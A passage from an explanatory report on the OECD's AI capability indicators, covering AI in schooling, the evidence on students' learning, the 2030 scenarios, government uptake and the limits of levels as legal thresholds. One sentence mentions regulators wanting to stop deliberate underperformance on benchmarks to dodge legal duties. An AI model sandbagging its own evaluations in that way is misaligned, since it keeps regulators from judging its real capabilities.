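A second reason is that learning one skill can build another. Spelling practice strengthens children's knowledge of how letters represent sounds, which helps them read, and handwriting seems to help them recognise letters. Fuster Rabella replies that the benefit of handwriting may come from seeing many versions of each letter, which a screen could also provide, and that spelling practice may matter more in English than in Spanish or Finnish, which have more regular spelling. He also points out that schools have traditionally taught reading and writing separately, but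 this reply is weak because children who learned to read in separate lessons still learned to write. He accepts that it may be worth mastering transcription before handing it over to AI, much as children usually learn basic arithmetic before they use calculators.

Ratings of AI can't settle this disagreement. LLMs learned to spell without learning to write by hand, so the order in which AI acquires abilities is no guide to how children learn. Finding out which steps a child can skip requires research on children, and the OECD would have to add that research to its framework before going from the finding that AI can do a task to the suggestion that schools could stop teaching it.

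Writing also helps people think. Fuster Rabella concedes that students often clarify an idea while turning it into a sentence, and that schools would lose something if they removed such work altogether. But he argues that students can learn just as actively by testing themselves, explaining an idea aloud or teaching it to someone else, and that some common written exercises, such as copying down a lecture word for word, do little for learning. He is more worried that students will have AI do their thinking as well as their writing.

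Finally, schools do more than prepare people for jobs. Fuster Rabella uses the educational theorist Gert Biesta's distinction between giving students knowledge and skills, introducing them to a society's norms and traditions, and helping them become independent people. Two ministries could accept the same ratings and reasonably make opposite decisions about how much history to teach. AI's progress is a strong reason to teach less of it for a ministry that values history mainly for the jobs it leads to, while AI's ability to write a good history essay matters much less to one that wants citizens who understand how their country came about.

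### Do students who rely on AI learn less?

In 1991 Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguished between what people can do with a tool and what they can still do without it. Abacus users often learn to calculate better in their heads, while people who rely on search engines may remember less of what they look up. For schools, what students can do without the tool matters most, and the evidence on how AI affects this is mixed so far.

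According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), OECD results from September 2026 show that students who never or almost never used AI to draft their writing assignments scored 509 on a science test, while those who did so every day or almost every day scored 481. The 28-point gap, adjusted for socio-economic status, corresponds to about a year and a half of teaching. The pattern was similar for students who used AI to summarise assigned reading or begin research on a topic.

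These figures don't show that AI caused the gap. Students who find schoolwork difficult may turn to AI more often, and two students from similar homes can differ a lot in ability and motivation. Students also reported their own AI use, and some may not have wanted to admit it. The gap is worth investigating with experiments, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much a student would gain by giving up AI.

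The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* draws on research more directly about learning. According to Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*, the report found that general-purpose AI tools may improve students' written work without improving their exam results. One would expect this if AI did some of the work for them. Tools designed for education seem to do better, and AI tutoring has improved results in early trials, particularly in mathematics.

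The scales can't measure the difference between a general chatbot and a tutoring program. Both may use the same LLM, so the language rating applies equally to both, but the chatbot may give the student the answer while the tutoring program asks for the next step. The OECD accepts this limit. A head teacher choosing software needs a trial in which students later take a test without it.

Some of the most encouraging results come from AI that helps teachers and tutors. According to figures from the *Outlook* reported by the Irish website Careers News, science teachers in England spent 31% less time on planning when they used AI, and pass rates rose by nine percentage points when less experienced tutors had its help. In both cases a person still did the teaching, so these results fit the OECD's idea of people and AI sharing a job better than the idea of AI replacing the teacher.

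The OECD (2026) also reports in the *Outlook* that 37% of teachers use generative AI, and warns that relying on it too much may erode their skills. A teacher who no longer plans lessons may get worse at seeing why one isn't working. Schleicher, in *Designing safe AI systems for education*, lists lesson preparation, feedback and grading among the tasks AI can support, and hopes this will give teachers more time to build relationships with students. A ministry could also use the saved hours to give each teacher more classes.

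## How have governments and the OECD used the indicators?

Outside its work on jobs and schools, the OECD has used the indicators mainly in a set of scenarios for AI in 2030, which describe each possible future using the indicators' levels. Some governments have taken up the scenarios, but there is little sign that they use the levels. The OECD wants the indicators to become a global reference point for governments, researchers and industry, and it plans to collect examples of their use.

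### What the OECD wants governments to do with them

In its June 2025 report, the OECD suggests that the indicators can help governments monitor AI. It considers them particularly valuable for carrying out the European Union's AI Act, which requires regular monitoring, and the OECD's own AI Recommendation, a set of principles for governments. *Responsibilities of the European Commission* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) lists tracking AI markets and technologies among the duties of the EU's AI Office. The nine ratings would give the office a convenient summary if the OECD published them regularly.

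The OECD also wants policy makers to be able to check companies' claims for themselves. If a company announces a robot that does housework, an official can look up the manipulation scale, where unloading a dishwasher is a level 4 task, and ask for evidence that the robot can handle hidden objects and moving parts. Somebody still has to get hold of the robot and test it.

The third purpose is to show which levels of AI performance may raise ethical or safety concerns. The OECD's examples are decisions for which nobody is accountable, and AI that acts on its own in warfare or health care. It doesn't say at which levels these concerns begin, which would be hard to do because the danger doesn't rise steadily with the level. For example, a robot at level 2 in manipulation would be alarming in an operating theatre because its skill is so limited. The risk depends on how much authority a hospital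 or an army gives a system, which the scales don't measure.

Governments could still use the levels to decide when to review their rules. For example, a system at level 4 in problem solving notices problems that nobody has pointed out, so a government could decide now to re-examine its accountability rules when the rating reaches 4.

### Four futures in levels

In March 2025, before the indicators came out, the OECD's expert group on AI futures was planning scenarios for AI capabilities (OECD, 2025). Hobbs and colleagues published the scenarios in February 2026, after the indicators team advised them on using the scales. The table shows the highest level AI might reach by 2030 in each scenario.

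| Scale | Progress stalls (same as November 2024) | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
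| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each scenario also has a story, a historical parallel and estimates of the length of task AI could complete. The parallel for stalled progress is passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960. The parallel for slowing progress is the discovery of antibiotics, which tailed off after the 1960s. Continued progress is compared to Moore's law, under which the power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and accelerating progress to DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster.

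The stories illustrate the levels. If progress slows, AI does well-defined computer tasks that would take a person hours or days, but someone still has to review its important decisions. If progress continues, AI completes month-long projects, such as developing software, and people set only the general direction. If progress accelerates, AI pursues broad goals on its own and revises them as circumstances change, though most robots still lag behind people.

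Hobbs and colleagues add variants in which some capabilities lag behind the others. "Digital-only AI" is the continuing scenario with vision held at level 3 and both robot scales at level 2. Warehouse and care workers would be much less affected in this variant than in the continuing scenario, so a labour ministry would plan very differently for it. In "Forgetful AI", weak memory also limits social interaction to level 2 and problem solving to level 3. A single score for AI's overall progress would hide these differences, so scenarios are probably the best use of the nine scales so far.

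The levels distinguish some scenarios less well than others. Language is at level 4 and social interaction at level 3 whether progress slows or continues, although the two scenarios describe very different assistants. For a "superintelligence" variant, Hobbs and colleagues rate seven domains ">5", which is above the highest level the OECD has described.

The levels seem to come from the stories and not from the estimates of task length, since the paper gives no rule for converting task lengths into levels. The estimates also contain at least one mistake. They put AI's horizon for scientific reasoning in 2030 at more than a month if progress slows but exactly a month if it continues, even though the slowdown scenario assumes slower growth from the same starting point.

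The nine specialists Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected AI in 2030 to fall between the slowing and continuing scenarios, but with little confidence. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, which gives governments reason to test their plans against several columns of the table rather than pick one as a forecast.

### Who has taken up the scenarios

The clearest government use is in Britain, although it is indirect. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists the OECD paper among its references and thanks Hobbs as an outside adviser. Its three paths for AI's capabilities roughly match the OECD's slowing, continuing and accelerating scenarios, and some of the wording is close. For instance, in both the slowest path and the OECD's slowing scenario, AI can deal with people or services on a user's behalf and has a basic understanding of people.

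The British paths compare AI directly with people instead of using levels. Depending on the path, AI in 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Officials can understand these comparisons without looking up a scale, but they give less detail on where AI would still be weak. The office expects capabilities to keep increasing and includes no path in which progress stops, whereas Hobbs and colleagues consider a plateau at about the 2025 level plausible.

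In the office's case study, the Department of Health and Social Care chose three of the five British scenarios, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check them. When it adapted the scenarios, the department treated highly capable AI as a given. Its open questions were whether the health system could use AI at scale, how to govern it, and whether Britain would build its own systems or buy them. A more precise forecast of AI's problem-solving level would therefore have changed little in this exercise.

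The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, also draws on the OECD's scenarios. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which assesses the evidence on general-purpose AI. The OECD says in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that its scenario paper contributed to the assessment. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report's scenarios draw on new OECD research and on work by the Forecasting Research Institute. In its summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says, like the report, that progress could slow or plateau by 2030, or continue.

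The two documents draw partly on the same people, so their agreement on the range of possible futures is weaker evidence than it looks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, was one of the nine specialists the OECD interviewed, and Hobbs and colleagues thank Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl and others on the Safety Report's writing team for their input.

An EU platform for digital skills has carried notices of both OECD reports, but the indicators have no documented role in applying the AI Act. In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced joint work with the OECD on evaluating AI policies, but that work concerns national strategies and investments rather than AI capabilities.

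To assess capabilities, the Commission's scientific service has turned to sources other than the OECD indicators. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) presented six outside studies meant to inform the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. One of them, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), recommends ADeLe, the method that rates how demanding test questions are, and combines a model's results in several domains into one measure of how general it is. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the OECD's metacognition scale, is one of its authors, and the British office thanks him too. People who worked on the indicators are therefore influencing policy even where the indicators aren't used.

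The few documented cases outside the OECD involve the scenarios or the people behind the scales. The indicators may have been used more widely, since ministries don't publish every briefing and a national strategy could mention the levels without attracting attention.

### Why a level makes a poor legal threshold

The EU studies show that a regulator needs a measure that can classify particular models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to identify such models using principal components analysis. This statistical technique condenses each model's scores on many benchmarks into a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models.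 These numbers show how close a model is to the leading ones.

They also want to stop companies from deliberately doing badly on benchmarks to avoid the legal duties that a high score can bring.

An OECD rating can't be used to enforce a threshold for a particular model because it covers a whole field. Even if experts rated a single model, its maker could challenge the result by arguing that a system must meet all of a level's description, not just most of it. A threshold at level 4 or 5 would be even harder to enforce because few tests exist at those levels.

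Buyers have a similar problem. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know how many fractures each product misses and how often it raises a false alarm, preferably on images from the hospital's own machines.

The scales are also too coarse to track fast change. Hobbs and colleagues mark gains of less than a full level as "<1", which shows that something improved but not by how much. In the slowing scenario, manipulation gets this mark even though the length of tasks AI can complete with a simulated robot arm grows about 40-fold.

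In the continuing scenario, the time horizon for software would reach 12 hours in early 2027. The Government Office for Science gives METR's figure for February 2026 as 12 hours, about a year earlier. METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. The OECD's published levels include no comparable figures.

This slowness is sometimes an advantage. A team revising a school curriculum doesn't want its starting point to change with every new model, and a minister explaining AI to the public will find "robots still need orderly surroundings" more useful than a time horizon. But an official deciding this year whether to expand cybersecurity staff needs the faster measure. Hobbs and colleagues print the levels and the task lengths side by side, and governments that use the scales would benefit from doing the same.

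### The OECD as an evaluator

The OECD argues that it is uniquely placed to assess AI because it is an intergovernmental organisation accountable to the public and has long compared skills internationally. The first point has some force, since AI companies publish scores for their own models and benefit from high ones, whereas the OECD has no AI product to sell. Its experience also matters, because it has learned through PISA how to get many governments to accept the same results, including unwelcome ones.

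The AI indicators don't automatically share PISA's authority. PISA scores come from students' answers to the same questions, so the OECD can publish its methods and critics can reanalyse the data. The AI ratings come mostly from the judgement of small groups of experts. The OECD's reputation may lead readers to trust them as much as test scores, although the OECD calls the indicators a beta version.

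Independence from AI companies also has a drawback, because company researchers know about results months before outsiders do. Of the nine specialists interviewed for the scenarios, eight were at universities and one was at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Government Office for Science also consulted people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Company researchers have an interest in how governments see AI, but the OECD could interview them too and state their affiliations next to their views.

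The OECD is also slow. Its scenario paper, like its ratings, was already months behind the technology when it came out. The British office was slow at first too, developing its first AI scenarios in 2023 and publishing them in 2025. But it had issued a full revision by June 2026, when the OECD had not yet updated its ratings.

The OECD's funding and membership are less visible problems. The German labour ministry supports the programme behind the indicators, and the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has signed a contribution agreement with the OECD for their joint policy work. Nothing suggests that funding or membership has influenced a rating, but governments have reasons to care about the ratings. A government might welcome a high rating if it wants money for retraining workers, or a low one if it hopes to avoid new regulation. Nine national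 delegations commented on the scenario paper, which is normal at the OECD. The organisation could guard against suspicion by publishing governments' comments on draft ratings with the experts' replies.

The OECD's membership also limits the indicators' use as a global reference point. The OECD does consult non-members, including India and Saudi Arabia, which were among the nine delegations. China is not a member and was not among the delegations, although the British office calls it the leader in open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run.
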